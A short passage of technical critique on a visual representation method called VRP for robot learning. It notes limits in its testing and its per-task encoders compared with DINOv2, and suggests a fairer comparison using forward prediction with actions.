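Hung and colleagues tested VRP only in simulation and only with successful demonstrations. The method also needs a separate encoder for each task, so it gives up the reuse that makes DINOv2 attractive.

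The comparison also left out forward prediction with actions, the reward-free objective with the best theoretical guarantee. Such a loss could pretrain a layer that combines image features with actions, which would allow a fairer comparison with VRP under EXPO.
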